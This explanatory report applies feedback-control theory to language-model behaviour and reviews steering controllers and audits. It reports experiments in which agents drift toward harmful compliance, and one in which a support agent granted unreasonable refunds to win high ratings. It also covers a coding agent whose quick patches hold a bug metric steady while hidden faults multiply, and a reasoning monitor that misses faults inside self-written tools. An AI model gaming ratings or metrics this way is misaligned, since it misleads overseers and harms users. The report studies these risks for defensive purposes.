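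*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a program that learns when a model should abstain from answering, using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The program picks a confidence threshold at random from 1,000 candidates and gradually favors those that perform well. A thumbs-down counts against every threshold that would have let that answer through, so the program learns about many thresholds at once. In a simulation with 15,000 questions and a target error rate of 10 percent, about 11 percent of the answers GPT-5.4 gave were wrong, compared with 19 percent without abstention.

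The method did worse when most questions were difficult. In a stream of 60,000 questions, 80 percent of them from the harder of two datasets, GPT-5.4 got 13.8 percent wrong, against a target of 10 percent. Across such mixtures, error rates were 16 to 21 percent on the harder dataset and 5 to 7 percent on the easier one. The guarantee covers only the whole stream, so users who ask hard questions can get wrong answers far more often than the target rate. Language models also graded the answers, and in a separate check one of these graders disagreed with people on about 8 percent of answers, which is a large error relative to a 10 percent target.

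A guarantee about the long-run average may be too weak for some customers. Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital whose contract limits the share of released answers that fail an automatic check in *Conformal Selective Acting*. The limit applies at every moment, so good answers later can't make up for an early cluster of failures. They tested adaptive conformal inference on 160 streams of questions arranged to be as difficult as possible, and it exceeded the limit at some point in 135 of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the long-run average. In four tests where the model kept retraining during use, the method stayed within the limit throughout in only one.

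Khosravi and Huo's own method releases answers only at confidence levels for which it has gathered strong evidence that the failure rate is acceptable. It never broke the limit in these tests. With live retraining, it answered at least 52 percent of questions, compared with at least 91 percent for adaptive conformal inference. But it answered nothing in 9 of the 16 difficult arrangements, although they describe it as avoiding total refusal in every setting.

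## How can the model get worse while the metric stays on target?

When a metric stays on target, the company knows that its controller is working, but not whether the model is still as good as it was when the company chose the target. The controller may be cancelling a decline that would otherwise show up in the metric. Its corrections may also damage something that nobody measures, or hold an average steady while one group of users gets worse service.

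### A slow decline behind a flat metric

Suppose customers gradually turn to topics that the model handles badly. D, the refusal rate without any correction, starts at 12 percent and rises by 0.1 points a day. The company removes half of each error (L = 0.5) with no delay, and the lever can lower the rate by at most 15 points. The error settles at 0.2 points, where each day's correction matches that day's increase (0.5·e = 0.1), so the refusal rate stays at 4.2 percent while the lever climbs from 8 points to its limit of 15 on day 72. The refusal rate starts to rise only after that, and it reaches 7 percent by day 100.

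Integral action masks the model's decline for as long as it can keep loosening the filter to compensate. During those 72 days, the looser filter also lets through more harmful requests. The company also comes to depend on a correction whose size it may not know. If a new release reset the filter to its original setting on day 72, the refusal rate would jump to 11.2 percent.

The lever's record would show the decline much earlier than the readings would. With 1,000 judged requests a day, the readings have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so staff would hardly notice a lasting shift of 0.2. The same noise gives the lever's position a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, but the decline moves it nearly 3 points in the first month.

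### An autopilot in icing conditions

Comair Flight 3272 crashed near Monroe, Michigan, on January 9, 1997, killing all 29 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), ice began to degrade the plane's performance four and a half to five minutes before the pilots lost control. Tunnel tests suggested a rough layer of ice no more than a quarter of an inch thick, which the pilots may not have been able to see. The NTSB concluded that, because the autopilot was flying the plane through a series of descents and turns, the pilots might not have noticed the gradual decline in performance.

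In the final turn to the left, the lift on the two wings became unequal and the plane started to roll too far. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to oppose the roll. For 14 seconds the wheel and the plane moved in opposite directions. When the roll passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and released its correction all at once. The plane rolled until it was nearly upside down before the pilots had their hands on the controls.

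Several of the warning signs the NTSB lists measure lever effort, such as heavy use of pitch trim and more engine power than steady flight normally needs. Pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the control wheel. The NTSB recommended that crews of such propeller planes fly by hand whenever they switch on the anti-ice systems. It also wanted an alarm when a plane banks or pitches beyond the range its autopilot is allowed to command, which was about 25 degrees of bank in that turn. The roll passed 30 degrees about eight seconds before the upset, so the alarm would have sounded by then.

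The NTSB named the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) inadequate standards on icing, deicing procedures and minimum speeds as the probable cause, not the autopilot. The plane was also flying slowly. But the autopilot had been on in at least four of the six earlier icing incidents with the same type of plane that the FAA describes in *Embraer EMB-120RT*. Brazil's regulator later banned the autopilot in icing conditions, then lifted the ban for planes with a low-speed alarm.

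### Corrections that feed a hidden problem

In the masking example, the decline came from outside the loop. Corrections can also cause one. Suppose an AI coding agent maintains a program, and the company wants to hold the number of open bug reports at a target. Let y be the number of open reports above the target and q the number of hidden faults in the code. Let u be the change that the agent makes to the number of open reports, so closing 20 of them with quick patches means u = −20. Each week,

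y_{k+1} = y_k + u_k + 0.2·q_k,

q_{k+1} = 0.95·q_k − 0.5·u_k.

In this invented example, 100 hidden faults produce 20 new reports a week. A quick patch removes the symptom but not the fault, and every second patch adds a new fault. Ordinary rewriting of old code removes 5 percent of the faults each week.

If the agent does nothing, the faults die out, but reports pile up in the meantime. If it patches every report in the week it arrives, then u_k = −0.2·q_k and y stays at exactly zero. Putting this into the second equation gives

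q_{k+1} = 0.95·q_k + 0.1·q_k = 1.05·q_k.

The faults now grow by 5 percent a week and double in about 14 weeks.

| Week | Reports above target, no patches | Hidden faults, no patches | Reports above target, all patched | Hidden faults, all patched | Patches that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 14 | 205 | 49 | 0 | 198 | 40 |
| 28 | 305 | 24 | 0 | 392 | 78 |
| 52 | 372 | 7 | 0 | 1,264 | 253 |

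Control engineers use the term "zero dynamics" for what the rest of a system does while a controller holds the metric at exactly zero. In this system the zero dynamics are unstable. By a theorem for equations like these, only one sequence of corrections keeps y at zero, so every controller that keeps it there makes the faults grow at the same rate.

A gentler controller doesn't solve the problem. Each patch closes one report immediately but adds half a fault on average, which causes two more reports before rewriting removes it. Patching therefore increases the number of reports in the long run. Even if the agent patches only a tenth of the excess reports each week, reports and faults both eventually grow by about 2.8 percent a week. Patching a smaller fraction slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

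The company has to change the lever or the metric instead. If a patch adds c new faults on average, exact control multiplies the number of faults by 0.95 + 0.2·c each week. The number falls if c is below 0.25, or fewer than one new fault for every four patches. With patches that careful, the company could hold the metric at its target while the faults die out.

The lever's record is useful here too, because the number of patches rises in proportion to the hidden faults. But it helps only because the faults eventually cause reports. If the patches exposed users' private data and nobody reported it, both the metric and the lever would look normal.

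### Fewer levers than behaviors

A company usually cares about more behaviors than it has levers for. Suppose that loosening a filter takes one point off wrongful refusals, y₁, and adds half a point to the share of harmful requests that get through, y₂:

y₁ = D₁ − u, y₂ = D₂ + 0.5·u.

Adding half of the first equation to the second gives

0.5·y₁ + y₂ = 0.5·D₁ + D₂.

The lever no longer appears in this sum, so no setting of the filter can change it. If D₁ rises by 3 points and the controller brings wrongful refusals back to their target, the share of harmful requests that get through rises by 1.5 points. With n behaviors and m levers, there are at least n − m independent combinations of behaviors that no controller can change. This follows from linear algebra and holds as long as each behavior changes in proportion to the levers. A second lever helps only if it affects the behaviors in a different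 ratio, so a prompt that also trades two points of refusals for one point of harmful requests would not help.

The same problem arises when the metric is an average over different groups. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 4 percent of harmless requests in every language, and a fifth of requests are not in English. A new release raises the refusal rate for non-English requests to 12 percent and leaves the English rate unchanged. The average rises by 1.6 points, so the controller loosens the filter until the average is back at 4 percent. If this lowers the rate by the same number of points in every language, the model now refuses 2.4 percent of harmless English requests and 10.4 percent of the others. The metric is on target, but non-English users are much worse off and the filter for English is looser than the company intended.

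### Experiments in which a score rises and something else gets worse

A model trained against a measurement can learn to satisfy only the measurement, as Goodhart's law suggests. Most experiments on such side effects maximize a score instead of holding it at a target, so they fit the mechanisms described here only loosely.

Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, reprints an early example from 2024. GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about 100 news headlines. In each round, GPT-3.5 compared the new post with the previous one, and the more engaging post became the starting point for the next round. Over 11 rounds the posts became more engaging, but a separate classifier also rated them as more toxic. Nobody trained the model during the experiment, so the feedback worked only through its prompt. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts weakened the effect but didn't remove it. This resembles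 a shortage of levers, because harsher wording raised both engagement and toxicity, and the loop responded only to engagement. But the experiment doesn't show that engaging posts have to be toxic.

El and Zou (2025) changed the models' weights in *Moloch's Bargain*. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each text. One method trained the models on the winning versions, and another also trained them to predict the simulated people's reasoning. GPT-4o then checked new texts for harmful content, which became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In a check with real people, Llama's trained sales pitches won 520 of 925 comparisons with the untrained ones, so the gains were not limited to the simulation.

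*Moloch's Bargain* reports that the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, an increase of 188.6 percent. With the same training method, Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, even though its posts, like Qwen's, became more popular. El and Zou report an average increase of 71.1 percent for this task across both models and methods, which obscures these opposite changes. In percentage points, the average increase is only about 0.5. Side effects can also appear without any benefit. Under the first method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent while its sales hardly changed. The harm therefore did not increase in a constant ratio to the score.

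Some agents update themselves during use, usually by storing lessons from past tasks and adding them to later prompts. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on seven models a memory drawn only from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests in each of three tests. For GPT-4o, the share of harmful requests carried out on a web-browsing test rose from 37 to 50 percent. When the memory kept growing during use, the share reached 51 percent, compared with 38 percent for a prompt of the same length without the memories. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories, which showed the agent how to complete tasks but not when to decline one.

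Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks prevented much of this decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Of these experiments, this one best matches the problem of having too few levers, because the memories changed the agents' readiness to act on harmful and harmless requests together. A second lever, such as a separate filter on harmful actions, might make it possible to adjust the two separately.

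*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports results closer to the hidden faults in the coding example. In one test, a coding agent summarized its own strategies over three rounds of software tasks. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 percent. In another test, a simulated customer-service agent stored its conversations along with the users' ratings. Its answers to ten test questions, checked every ten rounds, stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

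The stored lessons were a hidden state that didn't show up in the ratings. But no controller was holding the ratings at a target, and ten questions make a very small test. The decline was also abrupt instead of growing by a steady percentage. Safety fell gradually, over 200 steps, when Shao and colleagues studied models that trained their own weights on self-generated tasks. Because the decline can be abrupt or gradual, a company can't count on having time to react.

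*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, and compared each with a copy that started out identical but never updated itself. The updated assistants completed 47.2 percent of later tasks, while the copies completed 35.7 percent. But the updated assistants also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the copies failed none. One updated assistant, for example, had written a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

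The zero for the twins comes from the design of the search, which kept safety tests that the twin passed and looked for versions that the updated assistant failed. The difference was much smaller across all the versions tried, where the updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 and the twins failed 833. In 242 cases only the twin failed. The stored shortcuts resemble the hidden faults in the coding example, since they helped with one task and did harm in a later one. But Das and colleagues did not measure whether the shortcuts build up at a steady rate, and task completion was again a score to raise.

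### How a company could notice

An audit metric is a measurement that is never used to correct the model. Das and colleagues showed the assistants how well they had completed their tasks but never showed them their safety scores. A company could have people check a sample of conversations for privacy or honesty and keep the results from the team that tunes the model. This separation is hard to maintain. If the company edits the prompt after every bad audit, or releases only the versions that pass, the audit becomes part of the loop and the company needs a new audit.

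Audits should also report groups separately. In the language example, about 200 of 1,000 judged requests a day would not be in English. The 8-point gap between the two groups would be more than three times its standard error, so one day's sample would probably reveal it. Pan recommends testing over many rounds of feedback, with competing agents and unexpected errors, because a fixed set of questions can't show what happens once the model's own outputs start to influence it.

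A comparison group shows whether the corrections are causing a decline. The company could keep a small random share of users on the original settings, if this is safe for them. In the masking example, their refusal rate would climb to 11.2 percent by day 72, which would reveal the drift. In the coding example, the metric alone would be misleading. After 14 weeks, an unpatched copy of the program would have 205 excess reports and the patched program would have none, but the patched program would have four times as many hidden faults. The company therefore has to compare audit results as well.

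Every release also has to be compared with the same baseline version. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a 1 percent loss of safety compliance per generation would pass any single check, yet 50 such losses compound to about 40 percent. This figure is calculated rather than measured in real agents, but it shows why comparing each release only with the previous one is risky.

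Records of lever effort take almost no extra work to keep, because the controller already produces them. In the masking example, an alarm set at 12 of the lever's 15 points would sound on day 42, 30 days before the lever reached its limit. When people make corrections by hand, the company could count patches or the instructions added to a prompt. Effort can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a new group of customers, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model has become worse.

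A monitor can look for risks in the reasoning of agents that write it out. Das and colleagues built one for assistants based on the model Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the harmful outputs from assistants that had rewritten their instructions or memory procedures, but only 55 percent from those that had changed their tools. An assistant's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside a tool it wrote earlier, so the company also has to inspect the tools and their outputs.

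## What have controllers for language models achieved in experiments?

A loop that corrects a model once per release takes months to test, so researchers have mostly built controllers that act faster, from layer to layer, token to token, or one conversation turn to the next. Many of these controllers use activation steering. Researchers usually test them on toxicity, by having the model continue prompts that tend to provoke insults or threats and using a classifier to count the toxic continuations. Some of the controllers take no measurements while the model is running, so they are open-loop in use even though their designers borrowed the mathematics of feedback.

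### Treating layers as time

A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and each layer changes the activations from the previous one. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as the periods of a control loop. They presented their method, PID Steering, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The method starts from two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and averages the model's activations over each set at each layer k. The difference between the two averages, r(k), serves as the error because it measures how far the activations on toxic prompts are from those on harmless ones. Earlier steering methods add a fixed multiple of r(k) to the activations, so Nguyen and colleagues class them as proportional controllers.

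From one layer to the next, the error follows

r(k+1) = A·(r(k) − u(k)) + w,

where u(k) is the correction, A describes how the layer transforms small differences, and w is a new difference that the layer adds. In a real model, r, u and w are vectors, A is a matrix, and both A and w change from layer to layer. If all of them were single numbers and A and w were constant, a proportional correction u = K·r would make the error settle at

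r = w/(1 − A·(1 − K)).

With A = 0.9 and w = 1, the error is 10 without steering, 1.8 with K = 0.5, and 1 with K = 1. Even a correction that cancels the whole difference at every layer leaves an error of w, because each layer adds w after the correction. Proportional control of the refusal rate also left a remaining error.

PID Steering adds two terms to the correction, an integral term for the sum of the errors at earlier layers and a derivative term for the latest change in the error. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term cancels the part of w that a correction can reach if the gains are small enough, and that the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger. In an untrained network with 150 layers, the error under proportional control leveled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.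 In a trained model, the integral term usually has fewer layers in which to cancel w. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers, and w can be different at each of them.

The next table shows the results on 1,000 toxic or provocative prompts, averaged over ten runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here sentences from Wikipedia, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The proportional method is Mean-AcT, which computes its vectors layer by layer in the same way.

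| | Gemma2-2B, unsteered | Proportional | PID | Llama3-8B, unsteered | Proportional | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (%) | 4.17 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 5.80 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 13.98 | 14.92 | 15.22 | 9.06 | 9.83 | 9.56 |
| MMLU score (%) | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Proportional steering accounts for most of the drop in toxicity. The further gain from the integral and derivative terms is about as large as the spread between runs, so ten runs give it only moderate support. PID Steering reduced toxicity about eightfold as measured by the classifier, but three- to fivefold when a language model judged the same kind of output.

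PID Steering computes all its vectors before anyone uses the model. The design uses feedback, because each layer's vector accounts for the corrections at earlier layers. But during use, the model adds the same vectors regardless of what the user writes or how toxic the reply is becoming.

### Live corrections and local linearity

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, call PID Steering effectively open-loop for this reason. Their own controller, A-LQR, measures the activations at every layer as the model produces each token. The measurement β_k is the projection of the activations onto a direction v_k, which again comes from the difference between two sets of prompts. If the target is β*_k, the correction is

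u_k = (β*_k − β_k)·K_k·v_k.

A-LQR computes the gain K_k, a matrix, using the linear quadratic regulator, a classical method for linear systems. It minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections over all the layers together, so the calculation of an early correction includes the effect of later layers on it. The correction does not depend on past errors, so in the terms used here it is proportional control with optimized gains.

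Skifstad and colleagues calculate the gains from a linear model of each layer. The model is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Because a layer is not linear, its Jacobian depends on the text the model is processing, and recomputing it for every token would be far too slow. The method is therefore practical only if one Jacobian per layer is good enough for most texts.

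They tested this on Gemma-2-2B by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer and comparing the directions each one amplifies most. A score of 1 means that two Jacobians amplify the same directions in the same proportions. For unrelated texts, scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but were lower in the middle. For texts about the same subject, middle-layer scores were around 0.5. The evidence for reusing the gains is therefore stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle, but the comparison covers only the most amplified directions.

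A theorem bounds the deviation from a reference path when the linear model is imperfect. The deviation is at most what remains of the initial deviation plus what remains of the errors each layer has since added. For example, if every steered layer halves the existing deviation and adds at most 0.1, the deviation ends up no larger than about 0.2. The error from nonlinearity grows with the square of the deviation, so the bound is useful only near the reference path.

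The bound provably holds if the constant that describes each layer's nonlinearity is a true upper limit. Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constants from sampled runs, and in ten test runs the deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. An unusual prompt could exceed these estimates. The bound applies to activations, so it does not directly limit how toxic the text is.

They compared A-LQR with earlier methods on toxicity, using five sets of 1,000 prompts. They also built a PID controller that uses A-LQR's live measurements and targets. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

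| Model | Unsteered | Proportional, precomputed | PID Steering, precomputed | PID, live | A-LQR, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.64 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

In this test PID Steering had no clear advantage over proportional steering, and neither helped on the largest of the three models. The live PID controller did help there, which suggests measuring activations during use was worthwhile, but its targets also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live measurement. A constant vector reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B to 0.16 percent, almost as low as A-LQR, but the model's MMLU score fell from 79 to 61 percent. With A-LQR the score stayed within a point of its original value.

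Steering for truthfulness reduced performance on other tasks more. On questions that invite common misconceptions, A-LQR raised Qwen-2.5-14B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53 to 76, but the model's MMLU score fell from 78.8 to 71.7 percent. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the combined score rose from 55 to 85, and MMLU again fell by about seven points. The controller measured only the projection onto its chosen direction, so it could not respond to this loss.

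The target is also in units that mean little to a company. Skifstad and colleagues set it with a single number, λ, then had models continue "Once upon a time" while steering them toward various concepts. Raising λ made the concepts more common in the stories, but by different amounts. To hold the share of toxic answers at a chosen value, a company would first have to measure how λ affects that share.

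### Choosing which tokens to steer

Adding a vector at every token also changes tokens that already have the desired quality, which can damage the text for little benefit. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) keep the vector's strength fixed and use a controller to select which tokens to steer. Their method, CLABS (closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering), has a budget for the share of tokens it steers, such as half.

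At each token t, CLABS projects the activations onto a direction associated with the behavior, such as toxic language. It converts the projection to a score s_t in standard deviations from the typical value, with higher scores for activations closer to what the researchers want. The error is the shortfall from a target s*, and CLABS also keeps a leaky average of past errors:

e_t = s* − s_t,

ē_t = (1 − β)·ē_{t−1} + β·e_t.

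It then steers the token with probability

p_t = p_0 + κ_P·e_t + κ_I·ē_t,

or with probability 0 or 1 if the result is outside that range. In the experiments s* was 0.75, κ_P was 1, and κ_I and β were both 0.2, so the average covered roughly the last five tokens. The researchers adjusted p_0 until the share of steered tokens matched the budget. If p_0 is 0.1, the current error is 0.3 and the average error is 0.2, the probability is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.44.

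To find out when this loop is stable, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that the score responds linearly to steering:

s_{t+1} = φ·s_t + (1 − φ)·b + g·m_t + noise.

Here φ is the fraction of the score that carries over to the next token, b is the average score without steering, g is the effect of steering one token, and m_t is 1 if CLABS steers token t and 0 if it doesn't. Under this model, the loop is stable if

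0 ≤ φ − g·κ_P < 1 and 0 ≤ g·κ_I < (2 − β)·(1 + φ − g·κ_P)/β.

With the settings from the experiments, the second condition is easy to meet, because it holds for any g below 45. The first requires g to be no larger than φ. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the loop may still be stable when g exceeds φ.

The result is a theorem about the linear model, so it applies to a language model only as far as the linear model fits, and using it requires measuring φ and g. CLABS makes g unusually easy to measure. Among tokens with the same score and the same p_t, it chooses at random which ones to steer, which provides the random variation needed to estimate g. Comparing the next scores after steered and unsteered tokens would give g without the bias that feedback usually introduces.

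The theorem also assumes that p_t stays strictly between 0 and 1, which is doubtful under the experimental settings. With κ_P = 1, a change of one standard deviation in the score moves p_t across its whole range. If the scores follow a bell curve and vary as much under steering as in the calibration data, p_t would be at 0 or 1 for more than 60 percent of tokens. CLABS would then behave more like a simple threshold than the linear controller in the proof.

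A lasting error remains even in the linear model:

e = [(1 − φ)·(s* − b) − g·p_0] / [1 − φ + g·(κ_P + κ_I)].

When the error is steady, the leaky average equals the error, so the integral term only adds a little proportional gain. With φ = 0.5, g = 0.4, b = 0 and p_0 = 0.3, the steady error is 0.51 without feedback, 0.28 with the proportional term alone and 0.26 with both terms. A true running total would remove this error, but it could also wind up, meaning that it would keep accumulating error while p_t was at its limit.

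One experiment isolated the effect of feedback by steering half of the tokens with the same vector in every variant. On Gemma 2 2B, steering randomly chosen tokens lowered a classifier's toxicity score by 0.12. Choosing tokens with the integral term alone lowered it by 0.15, with the proportional term alone by 0.21, and with both by 0.24, twice the effect of random choice. Most of the gain came from the proportional term, which responds to the current error. Adding the integral term, which accumulates past errors, lowered the score by a further 0.03, not much larger than the spread of 0.02 over three runs.

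Eshraghi and colleagues also checked whether steering against toxicity made the same model worse at following 200 ordinary instructions. Two language models compared each steered answer with the unsteered one, so 50 percent means no preference.

| Method | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini (%) | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 23.0 | – | – |
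| CLABS | 20% | 22.8 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| CLABS | 50% | 23.9 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| CLABS | 80% | 26.5 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Random choice | 80% | 39.9 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| Every token | 100% | 41.2 | 43.2 | 44.9 |

CLABS steered four tokens in five with much less damage than random steering at the same rate. A simpler rule without memory, which steers the lowest-scoring tokens, did almost as well. At a budget of 80 percent, its perplexity was 27.8, and both judges found that its answers beat the unsteered ones slightly more often than the CLABS answers did. Results also depended on the behavior being steered, and when the researchers steered the model toward fear, GPT-5 mini chose the CLABS answers only 41 to 49 percent of the time.

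CLABS pushes an internal projection toward a target but doesn't measure toxicity itself. A separate classifier scores the finished text. If a new release changed the relationship between the projection and toxic language, the projection could look normal while the text became more toxic.

### A robot controller that hardly steered

Babu and colleagues controlled a robot model using measurements from outside the network. At each time step, their controller measures the height or speed of a simulated robot arm and uses PID to set the strength, capped at 20, of ten neurons associated with motion.

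The cap and the feedback seem to have kept steering from making the robot fail more tasks. With PID, the robot completed 71 percent of tasks when the researchers steered for height and 72.5 percent when they steered for speed, about the same as without steering. With a fixed strength of 20, it completed 27 percent when they steered for height and almost none when they steered for speed.

But the controller barely changed the arm's speed. The target was 30 centimeters per second, and the arm averaged 14.2 without steering and 14.3 with PID across four groups of tasks. Its average height hardly changed either. High task success is therefore weak evidence of good control, since a controller that did nothing would have achieved it too.

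A difference in units may be the explanation. With the published proportional gain of 4, an error of 16 centimeters per second gives a term of 64, which would hold the strength at its cap of 20, the setting that had ruined performance. If the program calculated in meters per second, the term would be only 0.64. That would be too weak to have much effect, which fits the results better.

In a second set of tasks, PID raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 and task success from 40 to 46 percent. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both speed and completed tasks, reached a speed of 21.4 and a success rate of 49 percent. Here steering did change the behavior without lowering task success, although the speed was still well below 30.

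### Keeping a model in its usual role

Language models can play many characters, and companies train them to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a way to measure how closely a model keeps to that role. They prompted models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and averaged the activations for each character. The "assistant axis" is the direction from the average character's activations to the default assistant's.

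Their correction, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the projection onto this axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the activations h at a layer become

h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

With τ = 10, a projection of 7 rises to 10, while a projection of 12 stays at 12. The correction uses a live measurement and removes the whole shortfall in one step. It has no delay at that layer, and it can't wind up because it has no memory. Lu and colleagues applied it at 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and at 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

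On 1,100 prompts that asked a model to adopt a harmful character, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without steering, so a 60 percent reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the responses harmful. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on these tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

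The best τ was close to the average projection of ordinary assistant answers. Capping therefore also changes many ordinary answers, which makes the stable test scores more informative. But the projection measures distance from the assistant, not harm. In Qwen 3 32B, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also followed the projection through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to their usual role when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

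These shifts mostly did not build up slowly inside the model. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the projection of the next answer, but only about 10 percent of the variation in the change from one answer to the next. If the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, a controller that corrects each turn using the last turn's error will often be late. Capping avoids this problem because it acts while the model is writing. But a user's messages depend on the earlier conversation, so a conversation can still get steadily worse.

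### Regulating the tone of a conversation

Gubernaut works from one turn to the next and needs no access to the model's activations. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes it as a controller that keeps a model calm when users are hostile. A small language model scores each user message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and for valence v, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. Ordinary code then updates a running total called arousal:

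arousal ← arousal + g·I·max(0, −v) − d.

A hostile message raises the total if it is intense enough to outweigh the constant d, and a friendly message lets it fall. When the total is high, or when a single message is extremely hostile, the program instructs the main model to respond to the evidence and not to mirror the hostility. It also lowers the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Separate rules cover repetition and the turns after an attack ends.

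The controller measures the user's messages as they arrive, not the model's replies. This is mainly feedforward control, because it corrects for a disturbance without checking the result. In real use, a calm reply might calm the user, which would close the feedback loop. In the tests, the hostile messages followed fixed scripts, so the model's replies couldn't change what the user wrote next.

Sharma tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and had all four judge the replies. The replies with Gubernaut were calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. On a five-point scale, the average improvement was 1.48 for Gemini, 0.61 for Claude, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm without Gubernaut.

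Sharma compared models using Gubernaut with the same models under a plain assistant prompt, but had not yet compared Gubernaut with a fixed instruction to stay calm. Sharma describes this as the most important next experiment. Without it, it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a controller.

A mistake in a practice run suggests that a fixed instruction could explain a good part of the result. The test program failed to pass on the valence scores, so the total never rose and the instruction for hostile messages never took effect. The results still met the criteria for success, which Sharma attributes to the rest of the design, including a calm default instruction and a lower temperature. Sharma fixed the error and repeated the practice run before starting the main tests.

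Sharma's main argument for the controller is that arousal rises during an attack and falls once the user apologizes, which a fixed prompt can't reproduce. But arousal is a number inside the controller, and it falls because the formula subtracts d. Judges rated the models' replies as calm after the apology, which is more relevant, but a fixed instruction might achieve that too. An early version of the measurement also had to be corrected because it used only intensity and so counted a heartfelt apology as further pressure.

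### From short tests to deployed systems

The controllers differ in what they measure and in how often they can correct it.

| Controller | What it measures | What it changes | One period | Live measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID Steering | average activations on two sets of prompts | activations | a layer | no |
| A-LQR | a projection of the activations | activations | a layer | yes |
| CLABS | a projection, with a short memory | which tokens receive a fixed vector | a token | yes |
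| Robot controller | the arm's height or speed | the strength of ten neurons | a time step | yes |
| Activation capping | a projection onto the assistant axis | activations | none, as it corrects at once | yes |
| Gubernaut | hostility and repetition in the user's messages | an instruction and the temperature | a turn | yes, but not of the replies |

A short test is enough to judge a fast loop, but not to detect a problem that develops over weeks. CLABS has a memory of about five tokens, so it has many chances to settle or oscillate within a text of 128 tokens. But a deviation that grows by 2 percent per turn is only 22 percent larger after the ten turns of a Gubernaut script, and noise could easily hide that increase. After 100 turns, the deviation is seven times its original size.

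Small samples also miss rare failures. A-LQR's toxicity rate of 0.12 percent means about six toxic continuations in 5,000, and the same rate would produce 1,200 in a million. Ordinary users provoke models less often than these test prompts do, but a large company handles far more than a million requests. If 1,000 test conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

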